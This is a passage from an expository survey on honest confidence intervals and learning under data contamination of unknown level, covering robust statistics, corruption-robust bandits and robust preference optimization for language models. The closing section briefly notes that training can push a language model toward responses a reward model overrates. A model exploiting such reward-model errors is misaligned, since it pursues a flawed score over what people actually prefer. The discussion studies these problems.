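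Even when the spread σ is unknown, a user who knows ε to within a factor of two can use the median and an estimate of σ to build an interval whose length has the optimal order, σ(1/√n + ε).

### The same problem for curves

Statisticians met this difficulty earlier, when they estimated curves of unknown smoothness. *On nonparametric confidence intervals* (Low, 1997) proved that if a confidence interval for a density must be valid for all curves in a smoothness class, its length cannot shrink at a faster rate when the true curve is smoother than the class requires. *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) developed a general theory for estimating features of a curve observed with Gaussian noise.

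One example is a confidence interval for the height of a curve at a single point, where the curve changes by at most a constant times d^β over a distance d. If the user knows β, the shortest possible intervals from n observations have length of order n^(−β/(2β+1)), which is n^(−1/3) for β = 1 and n^(−1/4) for β = 1/2. A user who has to allow for β = 1/2 cannot get intervals shorter than order n^(−1/4), even if the true curve has β = 1.

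The proof again compares two situations that are very hard to tell apart using the data, here a smooth curve and a rougher curve with a different height at the point. Cai and Low show that if two possible values are 1.645 standard errors apart, a 95% interval has expected length at least 45% of the distance between them, whichever value is true. The expected length for smooth curves therefore depends on the largest difference in height between a smooth curve and a nearly indistinguishable rough one.

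Cai and Low find that the penalty for adapting ranges from none to the loss of all benefit, depending on how the two classes of curves relate. For example, adapting need not slow the rate at which the interval shrinks if the user knows that the curve always decreases, because such a curve cannot have the narrow bumps that make adaptation difficult. With contaminated data, the penalty varies similarly with the error distribution. There is no penalty for uniform errors, Laplace errors remove any benefit of clean data, and Gaussian errors fall in between. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* makes a similar comparison and notes that an adaptive interval can shrink with Gaussian data, whereas adaptation is impossible in much of the literature on curves.

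### A smaller maximum

The user can shorten the interval by allowing for less contamination. For ε_max up to 5%, Luo and Gao prove that the optimal length for Gaussian data is of order

1/√n + ε_max/√(log(nε_max² + e)) + ε_max/√(log(ε_max/ε + e)).

If ε_max is at most 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 readings, only the first term matters and not knowing ε does not worsen the rate. The rate is also unaffected if ε_max is within a constant factor of the true level. Otherwise the length is nearly proportional to ε_max, and the logarithms show how much shorter an adaptive interval can be than the conservative one.

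The next table shows this for a million clean readings. Both intervals use the direct argument from the previous tables.

| Maximum level ε_max | Median interval, in grams | Interval from all thresholds, in grams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.074 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Lowering the assumed maximum for ε from 5% to 1% shortens either interval more than switching from the median to all thresholds does. The readings used to compute the interval cannot justify a lower maximum, but if an audit of about 300 randomly chosen readings finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%. An interval that relies on this audit has a guarantee of 90% instead of 95%, because the 5% chances of error in the audit and the interval can add up to 10%.

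Luo and Gao obtain the same order of length, with larger constants, when the maximum is raised to ε_max = 49%. At 50% or more, the bad readings can form a group that looks just like the sound ones, so no single interval can work. But with a maximum of 99%, at least 1% of the readings cluster around the true weight. Luo and Gao place an interval around each large enough cluster and report the union of these intervals. Each interval extends four standard deviations to each side, so they overlap unless the clusters are far apart. A laboratory whose readings gather at 50 and 100 grams would report two intervals, each several grams long, and one of them should contain the true weight.

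### Weaker coverage or restricted contamination

Researchers who study curves have also weakened the coverage requirement, for instance by requiring a band to cover the curve at most points instead of all of them. A single weight has no points to average over, but a laboratory could average coverage over batches. Suppose that 96 of every 100 batches of 10,000 readings are clean and that 5% of the readings in the other four are far too heavy. The median plus or minus 0.035 grams, its margin for clean data, then covers the true weight in more than 95% of all batches but misses it in about 99% of the contaminated ones. This may be enough for a factory that only monitors its total error, but it does not protect a customer who receives a contaminated batch.

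Restricting Q can preserve full coverage. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, assume that contamination affects which objects enter the study but not how they are measured. In the laboratory, some objects on the pan may be the wrong ones, but the scale works properly, so every reading has the same Gaussian error. For known σ, they prove that the optimal adaptive length is of order

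σ(n^(−1/4) + √ε/√(log(enε²))),

where the logarithm counts as 1 whenever it is smaller. On clean data the length thus shrinks like n^(−1/4), much faster than 1/√(log n) but more slowly than the usual 1/√n.

An example explains the exponent −1/4. Suppose 95% of the objects weigh 50.01 grams and 5% weigh 49.81 grams. The average is exactly 50 grams, and the main sign that the objects differ is an extra variance of 0.0019. About 550,000 readings are needed for this excess to equal one standard error of the estimated variance, whereas 10,000 clean readings are enough for a shift of 0.01 grams to equal one standard error of the mean. In general, a shift of r adds only about 19r² to the variance, and the variance estimate has an error of order 1/√n, so shifts smaller than order n^(−1/4) go unnoticed. If σ is unknown, the extra variance is not evidence of contamination, and Wang and colleagues prove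 that no adaptive interval can then be shorter than order σn^(−1/8).

The laboratory has to choose between the two models before it computes the interval. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval with guaranteed coverage under Huber's model cannot also reach the shorter optimal length when the scale is sound. Someone who only receives the data usually cannot rule out measurement faults and so needs Huber's model, but the person who ran the experiment may be able to justify the stronger assumption.

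## How the price of an honest interval depends on the problem

A confidence interval is honest if it keeps its stated coverage in every case the model allows, here at every contamination level up to ε_max. For the mean of n clean Gaussian readings, the width of an honest interval shrinks like 1/√(log n), instead of the 1/√n possible if the contamination level were known. The loss of precision is similar for a mean with many coordinates and can be greater for a yes-or-no outcome. For a slope in one kind of regression, not knowing the level widens the interval by at most a constant factor.

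### A Gaussian mean in many dimensions

Suppose each observation has d coordinates, and the sound observations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean θ and variance 1 in every direction. The interval becomes a region in d dimensions, and its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points, replaces the length. A user who knows ε can take a ball around the Tukey median with a diameter of order √(d/n) + ε, which is optimal. For unknown ε and ε_max = 5%, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* proves that the optimal diameter is of order

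1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The dimension has little effect on this rate. With a million clean observations, raising d from 1 to 100 multiplies √(d/n) by ten but 1/√(log(n/d)) by only 1.2.

To build the set, the user projects the observations onto each direction and applies the one-dimensional bound from the tails, which confines θ to one side of a flat boundary. The confidence set contains the points that satisfy all these bounds. Since the bounds must hold in every direction at once, the allowance for sampling error grows from order 1/√n to order √(d/n). The proof uses a constant of 300 in this allowance, so the formula gives no bounds with fewer than about 30 million observations per dimension. The theorem is therefore not yet practical, though a proof with a smaller constant would reduce the amount of data required.

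As in one dimension, the lower limit comes from clean data that closely resemble contaminated data with a shifted mean. In d dimensions, the shift may point in any direction, and the contaminated data look exactly Gaussian in all directions perpendicular to it. Someone who does not know the shift's direction can miss a discrepancy of order d/n per observation, compared with 1/n in one dimension, so n/d replaces n in the logarithm.

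### Why the optimal set is hard to compute

Nobody can check every direction, and even the number in a sufficiently fine grid grows exponentially with the dimension d. In 100 dimensions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, directions whose coordinates all have the same absolute value. Estimation does not have this problem, since fast estimators can adapt to an unknown ε.

The evidence that the difficulty is real concerns statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error of at most τ, called the tolerance. It has no access to individual observations, but it can use the answers to choose its next function. A user with real data can answer a query by averaging the function over about 1/τ² observations. Many common procedures fit this description, including many that minimize an average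 loss using its gradient.

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* proves that a statistical query algorithm producing honest sets of diameter m^(−1/2), up to a constant, must either make a number of queries exponential in some power of d or use a tolerance of order d^(−Ω(m)). Here Ω(m) means at least a constant times m. A tolerance that small requires d^(Ω(m)) observations. The result holds for m up to a small power of d.

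The proof constructs data with a shifted mean that simple averages don't reveal. With 5% contamination, one can move the center of the uncontaminated data by about m^(−1/2) in a secret direction and choose the bad data so that the first m moments (the averages of the first m powers) exactly match those of a clean Gaussian. An algorithm that examines only these moments then finds nothing unusual in any direction. Higher moments would reveal the shift, but the number to check grows quickly with the degree. In 100 dimensions, there are about 4.6 million products of coordinates up to degree 4 and about 47 trillion up to degree 10.

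To reach the optimal diameter at contamination level ε, such an algorithm needs m of order log(1/ε), so the number of observations it needs grows like d raised to a power of order log(1/ε). The exponential-time method needs only d times a power of 1/ε. This gap is evidence about one class of algorithms and does not rule out a fast method that uses individual observations in some other way.

A moment-matching algorithm comes close to the limit for this class, with d^(O(m)) observations and d^(O(m)) computing time, where O(m) means at most a constant times m:

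1. Compute a robust estimate of the mean from a separate part of the data.
2. For each level δ on a grid, look for weights on the observations, none larger than 1/(n(1 − δ)), that make the weighted moments agree with those of a Gaussian centered at the estimate. The smaller δ is, the more moments must agree.
3. Take the smallest δ for which such weights exist.
4. Report a ball around the estimate with a radius of order 1/√(log(1/δ)), or m^(−1/2) if that is larger.

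Because the weights are capped, the algorithm can ignore at most a share δ of the data. If the estimate is far from θ, ignoring a small share cannot make the moments agree, so δ and the ball both stay large. Step 2 compares moments instead of whole distributions because a tiny error in the estimate would make a full comparison fail in the tails.

The resulting diameter exceeds the optimal one by a term of order m^(−1/2), and the lower bound shows that statistical query algorithms of this complexity cannot avoid this excess. Each δ requires solving only a linear program. But with the constants in the published algorithm, the radius of a 95% set is finite only for samples of more than about 3 × 10¹⁷ observations, where it starts at 7.8 standard deviations.

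### A proportion

Not knowing the contamination level can widen an honest interval more when the data are yes-or-no. Suppose an inspector opens n boxes of k parts each and records the number of defective parts in each box. The uncontaminated records follow a binomial distribution with defect rate p, and a share ε of the records may contain anything. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* studies this model.

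With one part per box, the inspector has the same problem as the insurer with 10,000 policies. If 10% of the records show a defect and the inspector cannot rule out that 10% of the records are false, the interval must contain both 0 and 10%, however many boxes the inspector opens.

The choice of ε_max limits this ambiguity. False records cannot remove sound ones, so the recorded share F of defects must be at least (1 − ε_max)p, and that of good parts at least (1 − ε_max)(1 − p). For ε_max = 5% and unlimited data, these conditions allow the following defect rates.

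| Recorded share of defects | Defect rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47.4% to 52.6% |
| 10% | 5.3% to 10.5% |
| 1% | 0 to 1.05% |
| 0 | 0 |

A worst-case analysis over all p would give only a lower bound of about 5 percentage points on the interval's width. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* therefore uses local optimality, which compares intervals separately at each value of p. This distinction matters most when p is near 0 or 1. If all 10,000 records show no defect, a valid 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.15%, even if the inspector knows only that ε is below one half.

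When each box holds more parts, each record contains more evidence about p, so false records can account for only smaller changes in the defect rate. Suppose p is one half and ε_max is 5%. Raising the rate from p to p + r multiplies the probability of a sound record by at most (1 + 2r)^k, the factor when all k parts are defective. False records can account for the whole difference as long as this factor is at most 1/0.95, which allows r to be up to about 0.026/k. The same holds for a shift downward. Every honest interval is therefore at least about 0.05/k long at any sample size, which is 5 percentage points for k = 1 and 0.05 percentage points for k = 100.

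Somewhat larger shifts could be detected only from boxes with unusually many or unusually few defects, which are rare. That is the Gaussian problem again, since a binomial distribution with many trials is nearly normal. If p is not close to 0 or 1, the optimal length for unknown ε is of order

(1/√k)·(1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/k.

On clean data, the 1/k term matters most until k is of order log n. Once k is larger, quadrupling the number of boxes hardly changes the interval's length, but quadrupling the number of parts taken from each box halves it.

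The full local rate for unknown ε is the smallest of three quantities, plus (1/k)(1/n + ε). The three quantities are p, 1 − p and

√(p(1 − p)/k)·(1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/k.

When ε is known, the optimal interval length is of order √(p(1 − p)/k)·(1/√n + ε) + (1/k)(1/n + ε). An estimator that isn't given ε can still achieve error of this order, so not knowing ε lengthens the interval without increasing the order of the estimation error.

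The method tests each candidate defect rate against higher and lower ones and keeps the rates that the tests don't reject. For binomial data, the remaining rates may have gaps between them. The inspector closes the gaps by rejecting a rate as too low only if the tests also reject every lower rate as too low, and rejecting a rate as too high only if they also reject every higher rate as too high. The guarantee requires ε_max and 1/n to be below a small constant. The same construction works for Poisson counts.

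It fails for the random network in which an adversary controls all the links of some nodes. The best error for estimating the link probability has the same order as in the binomial problem with k = n, but no honest interval can become shorter as ε falls. According to *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, an honest interval that did become shorter would yield a test for hidden communities in cases where earlier work had proved that no test can find them.

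### A slope in regression

In some regression problems an honest interval is no longer, up to a constant, than one that uses ε. Suppose the laboratory checks its scale by adding or removing small random weights x and recording the change y in the display. The model is

y = βx + z,

where the slope β should be 1 and z is the error of the reading. A share 1 − ε of the errors are standard normal, and the rest may be anything. The crucial condition is that all errors, including the bad ones, are independent of x, so the display must not fail more often or differently under heavier loads.

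Dividing y = βx + z by x gives y/x = β + z/x. If x is symmetric around zero, then so is z/x, whatever z is. For example, a faulty display that always reads too high makes y/x too large when x is positive and too small when x is negative. The slope β is therefore the median of y/x, so the distribution of the data determines it even if every reading is bad.

Precision still depends on the sound readings, because huge errors scatter the ratios widely. According to *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, the best error for a single slope is of order

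1/((1 − ε)√n).

At ε = 90%, the error is ten times as large as on clean data, and the laboratory needs 100 times as many readings to compensate. The error still tends to zero as n grows.

The interval reaches the same order of length without ε. For a candidate slope b, the laboratory computes

S(b) = (1/n) Σ xᵢ·sign(xᵢb − yᵢ),

where sign is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. At the true slope, xᵢb − yᵢ is just −zᵢ, so each term is xᵢ or −xᵢ depending on the error. If the weights x are standard normal and independent of the errors, these sign changes do not affect their distribution, and S(b) lies within 1.96/√n of zero with at least 95% probability. The laboratory keeps every b that meets this condition. The threshold is the same for every ε and every kind of bad error.

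The interval automatically gets longer as the share of bad readings grows. If b is wrong by a small amount r, the sound readings move S(b) by about 0.8(1 − ε)r, while readings with huge errors barely change it. With more bad readings, S(b) therefore changes more slowly, and more candidates remain in the interval. With 10,000 readings, the interval is about 0.05 long on clean data, 0.10 if half the errors are huge, and 0.5 if 90% are. The usual least-squares interval for clean data would be 0.04 long.

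When the regression has several covariates, the user first removes the influence of the other covariates from y and from the covariate of interest. Least squares is enough for the covariate of interest, since the covariates are uncontaminated, but y requires a robust fit with Huber's loss. The user also replaces the sign function with a smooth curve, so that small errors in these adjustments have little effect on S(b). With p covariates, the proof requires p²/(n(1 − ε)⁴) to be small. Nobody knows whether the sample size must grow with p² under this kind of contamination.

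*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* tests the method on simulated data with 20 covariates, 200 or 1,000 observations and up to 80% contamination. The method's coverage stayed above 95% throughout. A bootstrap based on Huber regression gave intervals of good length, but their coverage tended to fall below 95% even at low contamination, and they took 25 to 180 times as long to compute. The method's own coverage fell below 95% at high contamination when its cautious threshold was replaced with the usual normal one.

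The advantage disappears if contamination can depend on x. Clean data with a slope of zero can have exactly the same distribution as data with a slope of 0.07 in which 40% of the readings have bad errors that depend on x. If contamination can also change x, contaminating one third of the readings is enough to make a slope of 0.01 indistinguishable from zero. Both examples allow the sound data a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 1, so they apply to users who do not know the spread exactly. For such a user, an honest interval must contain both slopes at any sample size. A laboratory that chooses the weights at random can better defend the assumption that contamination is independent of x than one that analyzes whatever loads its customers brought in, but it must still check that heavy loads do not cause faults.

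### Outliers with the same measurement noise

In Efron's two-groups model, the wrong objects may have any weight, but the scale measures them as accurately as the right ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sequencing experiment in which some cells of another type slip in among the intended ones, while the laboratory sequences every cell properly. If ε is known, the optimal interval has length of order

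σ(1/√n + ε/√(log(enε²))),

where the logarithm again counts as at least 1. If ε is unknown but σ is known, n^(−1/4) replaces 1/√n and √ε replaces ε.

The method of Wang and colleagues uses the characteristic function, the average of e^(itX) over the readings X, which is a complex number for each frequency t. Its size, meaning its distance from zero, is at most 1 for any distribution. Adding independent Gaussian noise multiplies it by e^(−σ²t²/2), so a user who knows σ can divide the noise out. What remains is the characteristic function g(t) of the objects' actual weights. For each candidate weight μ, the user then computes

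2e^(−iμt)·g(t) − 1.

If μ is the true weight, the sound objects contribute 2(1 − ε) − 1 = 1 − 2ε, and the wrong objects contribute at most 2ε. The size is therefore at most 1 for every ε up to one half, whatever the wrong objects weigh. If μ differs from the true weight by r and the data are clean, the size is about 1 + r²t². The user rejects candidates whose size exceeds 1 by more than sampling error can explain.

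At frequencies of order 1/σ, the sampling error is of order 1/√n, so the check detects an error r once r²/σ² exceeds that order, or equivalently once r is above order σn^(−1/4). Wrong objects can hide an excess of order ε, so r²t², where t is the frequency, must also exceed order ε. Raising t makes the excess larger, but dividing out the noise then magnifies the sampling error by e^(σ²t²/2). The best compromise is a frequency of about √(log(enε²))/σ, which gives the term with √ε.

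A wrong candidate can also pass at one frequency because e^(−iμt) is periodic in μ. The user avoids this by starting from a conservative interval, of length order σ/√(log n), and checking only the candidates inside it at about log n frequencies. This takes polynomial time, unlike computing the optimal set in many dimensions.

If σ is also unknown, the user can mistake the extra variance from wrong objects for measurement noise. Suppose 95% of the objects weigh 50.01 grams. Of the remaining 5%, nine in ten weigh about 49.73 grams and one in ten weighs about 50.57 grams. The weights then average 50 grams and have no skewness. If the scale's standard deviation is 0.997 grams, the readings also have the same variance as clean readings with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The lowest moment that differs is the fourth, and the difference equals one standard error only after about 48 million readings.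 When σ is known, the difference in variance reaches one standard error after about 550,000.

The difference in the fourth moment grows like r⁴, and the sampling error is again of order 1/√n, which explains the lower bound of order σn^(−1/8). For ε_max up to one third, Wang and colleagues construct an interval of length at most of order

σ(n^(−1/8) + ε^(1/4)/√(log(enε²))).

The method tries many values of the variance with each candidate weight, and adds a second check that compares frequency t with frequency 2t. On clean data, the interval's length has the best possible order. Whether the ε^(1/4) term is also optimal remains open.

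They also find that the rate worsens when ε_max exceeds one third. This is probably because three equally spaced groups with shares of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 have the same kurtosis as a normal distribution, so when one third of the objects are wrong, even the fourth moment can match that of a normal distribution.

### The rates compared

The table lists the optimal lengths up to constant factors, except that the length for two groups with unknown σ is an upper bound. The proportion row applies when p is not close to 0 or 1. The last column gives the increase in sample size needed to halve the interval's length when ε is unknown and the data are clean.

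| Problem | Length, ε known | Length, ε unknown | Sample needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, bad errors independent of x | 1/((1 − ε)√n) | the same | 4 times as large |
| Two groups, σ known | σ(1/√n + ε/√(log(enε²))) | σ(n^(−1/4) + √ε/√(log(enε²))) | 16 times as large |
| Two groups, σ unknown, ε_max up to 1/3 | as above | σ(n^(−1/8) + ε^(1/4)/√(log(enε²))) | 256 times as large |
| Gaussian mean in d dimensions | √(d/n) + ε | 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) | n/d raised to the fourth power |
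| Proportion, k trials per observation | (1/√n + ε)/√k | (1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)))/√k + 1/k | impossible once the length is near 1/k |
| Slope, contamination of x and y, spread unknown | 1/√n + ε | does not shrink | impossible |

The order of the rows reflects how closely contaminated data with a different true value can match clean data. Bad errors that are independent of x cannot mimic a different slope, because the random sign of x cancels their effect on average. In the two-groups model, the wrong objects can bring the mean back to its clean value, but they have the same measurement noise as the others, and they change the variance or the fourth moment. Huber contamination of Gaussian data can take any shape, so a wrong center can be detected only from a shortage of readings far out in the tail. Yes-or-no data have no tail, so contamination can mimic a small shift exactly.

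## Learners that update on partly corrupted feedback

The methods so far work on a sample that has already been collected. Many systems instead learn while they act, and their choices determine which data they get next. A website that recommends restaurants, for example, receives ratings only for the restaurants it recommends. Corrupted feedback can then distort the current estimate and also keep the learner from collecting the data that would correct it.

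### Bandits and corruption budgets

A bandit problem is the simplest model of this situation. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of several options and observes a random reward between 0 and 1 for that option alone. Regret is how much less total reward the learner earns than it would by always choosing the option with the highest average reward. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round tends to zero.

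Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, measure bad feedback by its total size. For each round, they take the largest amount by which an adversary alters any option's reward, then add these amounts over all rounds. The corruption budget C is an upper limit on this sum.

If a website collects 10,000 ratings and 5% of them are wrong by a full point, the corruption budget C, which is the total size of the errors, is 500. The budget is the same if all 10,000 ratings are off by 0.05. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses the conversion C = εT for errors spread evenly like this, where ε is the error in each rating and T is the number of ratings. With n = T, the contamination radius ε√n becomes C/√T, which is 5 in this example. A budget is useful only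 when errors are bounded, and *CRIMED* (2023) treats unbounded corruption as a separate problem.

### Early corruption can remove the best option

Suppose restaurant A pleases 70% of its guests and restaurant B pleases 50%. A standard rule, active arm elimination, recommends them in turn and drops the lower-rated one when their average ratings differ by more than the sum of their margins of error. For 10,000 visitors and 95% confidence, Lykouris and colleagues set each margin at about √(13.6/n) after n ratings of each restaurant.

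An adversary turns every early rating of A into 0 and every early rating of B into 1. After 55 ratings of each, the averages differ by 1, which is more than the sum of the margins, 0.994, so the rule drops A. The adversary changed only about 66 ratings, less than 1% of the total. Because the website never recommends A again, honest ratings cannot correct the mistake, and about 1,980 fewer guests are satisfied over the remaining rounds. In a finished sample with 5,000 ratings of each restaurant, the same 66 changes would only narrow the gap from 20 percentage points to about 18.7.

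A user who knows C can prevent this by adding C/n to each margin, but this slows learning when the ratings are clean. For unknown C, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of the rule and pick one at random in each round, choosing each copy half as often as the one before. A copy that runs in one round in 512 receives on average 1/512 of the corruption, or about one of every 500 altered ratings. When a slow copy drops an option, all the faster copies drop it too.

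The regret is at most proportional to C, apart from logarithmic factors and the usual clean-data term. With 10,000 visitors, however, the copy that runs in one round in 512 would collect only about 20 ratings, so the guarantee is informative only for much longer runs. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that this dependence on C is unavoidable for learners whose clean-data regret grows only like log T. For some corruption budgets, such a learner has regret of order C with constant probability, even if it is designed for corruption that is either zero or one known amount.

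### Separate data for every assumed budget

Lepski's method compares an estimator's answers at several assumed contamination levels on the same data. A bandit learner cannot do this because the level it assumes affects which data it collects. A learner tuned for a budget of 500 corrupted ratings recommends the apparently worse restaurant more often than one tuned for zero, and running one learner does not reveal the ratings the other would have collected.

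Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare rewards instead of estimates:

1. Run one copy of a learner for each assumed budget, starting near √T and doubling each time.
2. In each round, pick the copy with the lowest budget about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. Update only the copy picked.
3. Scale up each copy's total reward to allow for how rarely it ran.
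4. If a copy with a lower budget has earned less than one with a higher budget, by more than chance and the regret bounds allow, discard the lowest budget and start again.

With 10,000 rounds, the corruption budgets might be 128, 256, 512 and so on. The copy for 512 runs in one round in eight, so it is exposed to about 64 units of corruption if C is 512. The copy for 128 runs in half the rounds, so it is also exposed to about 64 units if C is 128. All the copies therefore need about the same tolerance, which keeps the cautious ones from reducing performance too much.

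Wei and colleagues apply this to problems in which an action also affects the situation the learner faces next. When the number of situations is finite, they prove that a learner that doesn't know C can achieve regret of order √T + C, which is the best possible rate, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) uses the same conversion for nonlinear models.

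The proof requires the adversary to fix each round's corruption before the learner draws its action. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) describes a stronger adversary that sees the action first. This adversary can use its corruption budget only in rounds where the learner tries a rarely chosen action, whose reward then carries a large weight. The paper's method for this adversary again takes C as an input.

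### Confidence bounds when the adversary sees the choice

Many learners choose the option with the highest upper confidence bound, which makes them try options they know little about. These learners need a valid margin of error as well as a good estimate, and when the contamination level is unknown, the margin is usually harder to obtain.

He and colleagues study this rule when an option's average reward is a linear function of d known features. In earlier methods, corruption could add an amount of order C to the margin, and this multiplied the regret by C. He and colleagues give each observation the weight

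min(1, α/u),

where u measures the uncertainty of the chosen option's predicted reward and α is a threshold. Corruption then adds at most αC to the margin. Setting α in proportion to √d/C keeps this addition no larger than the part due to noise, and the regret is of order d√T + dC, the best possible up to logarithms.

A user who doesn't know C must choose α from an assumed budget. If that budget is at least C, it replaces C in the regret bound. If it is lower than C, the regret can be of order T. For a million rounds and ten features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 20,000 with an assumed budget of 1,000 and 110,000 with a budget of 10,000. With a budget of 50,000, or 5% of the rounds, it is 510,000. These bounds are the same even if the feedback is clean.

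The two-restaurant example shows that better tuning would not remove this dilemma. Suppose a learner's average regret on clean data is at most 200 over 10,000 rounds. If A pleases 70% of guests and B pleases 50%, the learner recommends B at most 1,000 times on average. Suppose instead that B pleases 90%. An adversary who sees each recommendation can corrupt enough of B's ratings to make B appear to please only 50%, which uses up 0.4 of the budget per recommendation of B, or about 400 in all. The learner receives the same data as before, so it recommends A at least 9,000 times and has a regret of at least 1,800. If the learner randomizes and the adversary must act before seeing its choice, the adversary would have to corrupt B's rating in every round in which the learner might choose B, which could use up 4,000.

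He and colleagues prove a general result: if a learner's regret on clean data is at most R, a corruption budget of order R/d is enough to force regret of order T. For the best clean-data rate, R = d√T, that budget is of order √T, or roughly 0.1% of the rounds when T is one million. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) points out that a learner that knew the budget could still keep its regret well below T in this case.

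Not knowing the contamination level can increase regret even against a weaker adversary, if the regret bound has to hold with high probability. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves this for a seller who sets prices, using attacks that the adversary fixes in advance. In the clean case, customers buy at any price up to 1/2, and the seller can learn whether they would pay more only by trying higher prices. Each higher price loses a sale, so a good seller tries few of them, and the adversary can falsify the responses during a period when the seller tries hardly any.

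### A random share of corrupted rounds

*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) replaces the budget with Huber's contamination level, ε. Rounds are corrupted at random, and an adversary chooses the feedback for those rounds after seeing the action. At ε = 5%, only about five of the first 100 rounds are corrupted, so the adversary cannot control the feedback in the opening phase as it did in the restaurant example.

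For a choice among K options with linear rewards and noise of standard deviation σ, they prove that a fast algorithm has regret, counted in uncorrupted rewards, of at most order

σε√(K log(1/ε))·T,

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. The result holds for any fixed ε below 0.499. Unlike the regret of a good learner on clean data, this bound stays proportional to T. In online regression, where the learner predicts each response before seeing it, no method can avoid an error that grows like T. If the inputs never change, the task is to estimate a Gaussian mean, so the squared error per round is at least of order ε²σ².

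The algorithm takes an upper bound on ε as an input. For two options, ignoring constants, raising this bound from 5% to 20% raises the main term from 0.12σ to 0.36σ per round. The theorems do not cover a learner without such a bound.

They also depend on the corrupted rounds being random. Suppose a response depends on a feature that is present in only 5% of the observations. An adversary who can choose which 5% to corrupt will corrupt exactly those, and the learner cannot tell whether the feature raises or lowers the response. Chen and colleagues use this example to prove that the error must grow with the size of the feature's effect, even in a finished sample.

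### Preference labels with an unknown error rate

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two responses. They can fit a reward model to these labels and train the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

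The usual noise model is narrower than Huber's. In *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025), each label is reversed with the same probability ε, which is below one half, and plain DPO is not robust to such reversals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss for known ε. Let L be the DPO loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

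[(1 − ε)L − εL′]/(1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss equals the loss on the true label when averaged over random label reversals. According to the guide, ε between 5% and 20% covers most real annotation noise, which still leaves the user a wide range to choose from.

The formula also gives the effect of assuming a rate β that differs from ε. If a share p of the recorded labels favors response A, a model that can fit the pair exactly learns a preference of (p − β)/(1 − 2β). The table applies this to a pair for which 70% of people prefer A.

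| Assumed rate β | No labels reversed | 5% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 70% | 68% | 62% |
| 5% | 72% | 70% | 63% |
| 20% | 83% | 80% | 70% |

These are calculations for unlimited data, not measurements on trained language models. They show that a cautiously high guess is not safe here, unlike in a trimmed mean. If 90% of people prefer A, the labels are clean and β is set to 20%, the formula gives 117%. The loss then has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the two responses further apart.

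*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a different formula for robust DPO, (1 − ε)L + εL′. This is label smoothing, which pulls every learned preference toward 50%. With ε = 20%, it turns the 70% preference into 62% on clean labels and 57% when 20% of labels are reversed. It does not correct for the reversals, but it keeps the learned preference between 20% and 80%, so overestimating the reversal rate puts preferences too close to 50% instead of too far from it.

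### Replacing the error rate with something else

Several newer methods estimate the contamination rate or judge each label separately. According to *PORT* (2026), ROPO adjusts its smoothing to an estimated noise level, and Dr.DPO weights preference pairs by estimated noise rates. Filtered DPO scores each pair with a pretrained reward model and discards those whose margin falls below a threshold. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes RE-PO, which estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights both the recorded preference and its reverse.

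Labels alone do not determine what fraction of them are wrong, just as readings alone do not determine ε. If 62% of the labels favor A, every label may be correct, or 70% of people may prefer A and 20% of the labels may be reversed. Any estimate of the error rate therefore depends on assumptions about true preferences. Filtering depends instead on assumptions about the reward model and the threshold, and a reward model trained on similar labels may share their errors. A trusted sample of checked labels would help here too.

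*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty, because people disagree and the same person may judge differently at different times. It proposes a distributionally robust method, which guards against a range of preference distributions around the observed one. The user no longer supplies a reversal rate but must still choose the width of this range.

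People also compare finished models by their wins and losses on leaderboards, where somebody may forge records. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) studies claims that stay valid as records arrive, and makes a fixed allowance for each corrupted record. This allowance must be more than twice as large if an attacker can choose which genuine losses to turn into wins than if the attacker can only add forged wins. An evaluator who doesn't know how many records are forged could report the largest number of forgeries at which the claim still holds, and readers could judge whether that many are plausible.

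### When the number of bad examples matters more than their share

A reward model scores many different responses, so its average error is a poor guide to its error on any particular one. Training can make the language model produce more of the responses that the reward model overrates. If wrong labels early in training lead the language model to stop producing a good kind of response, later comparisons may not include that kind at all.

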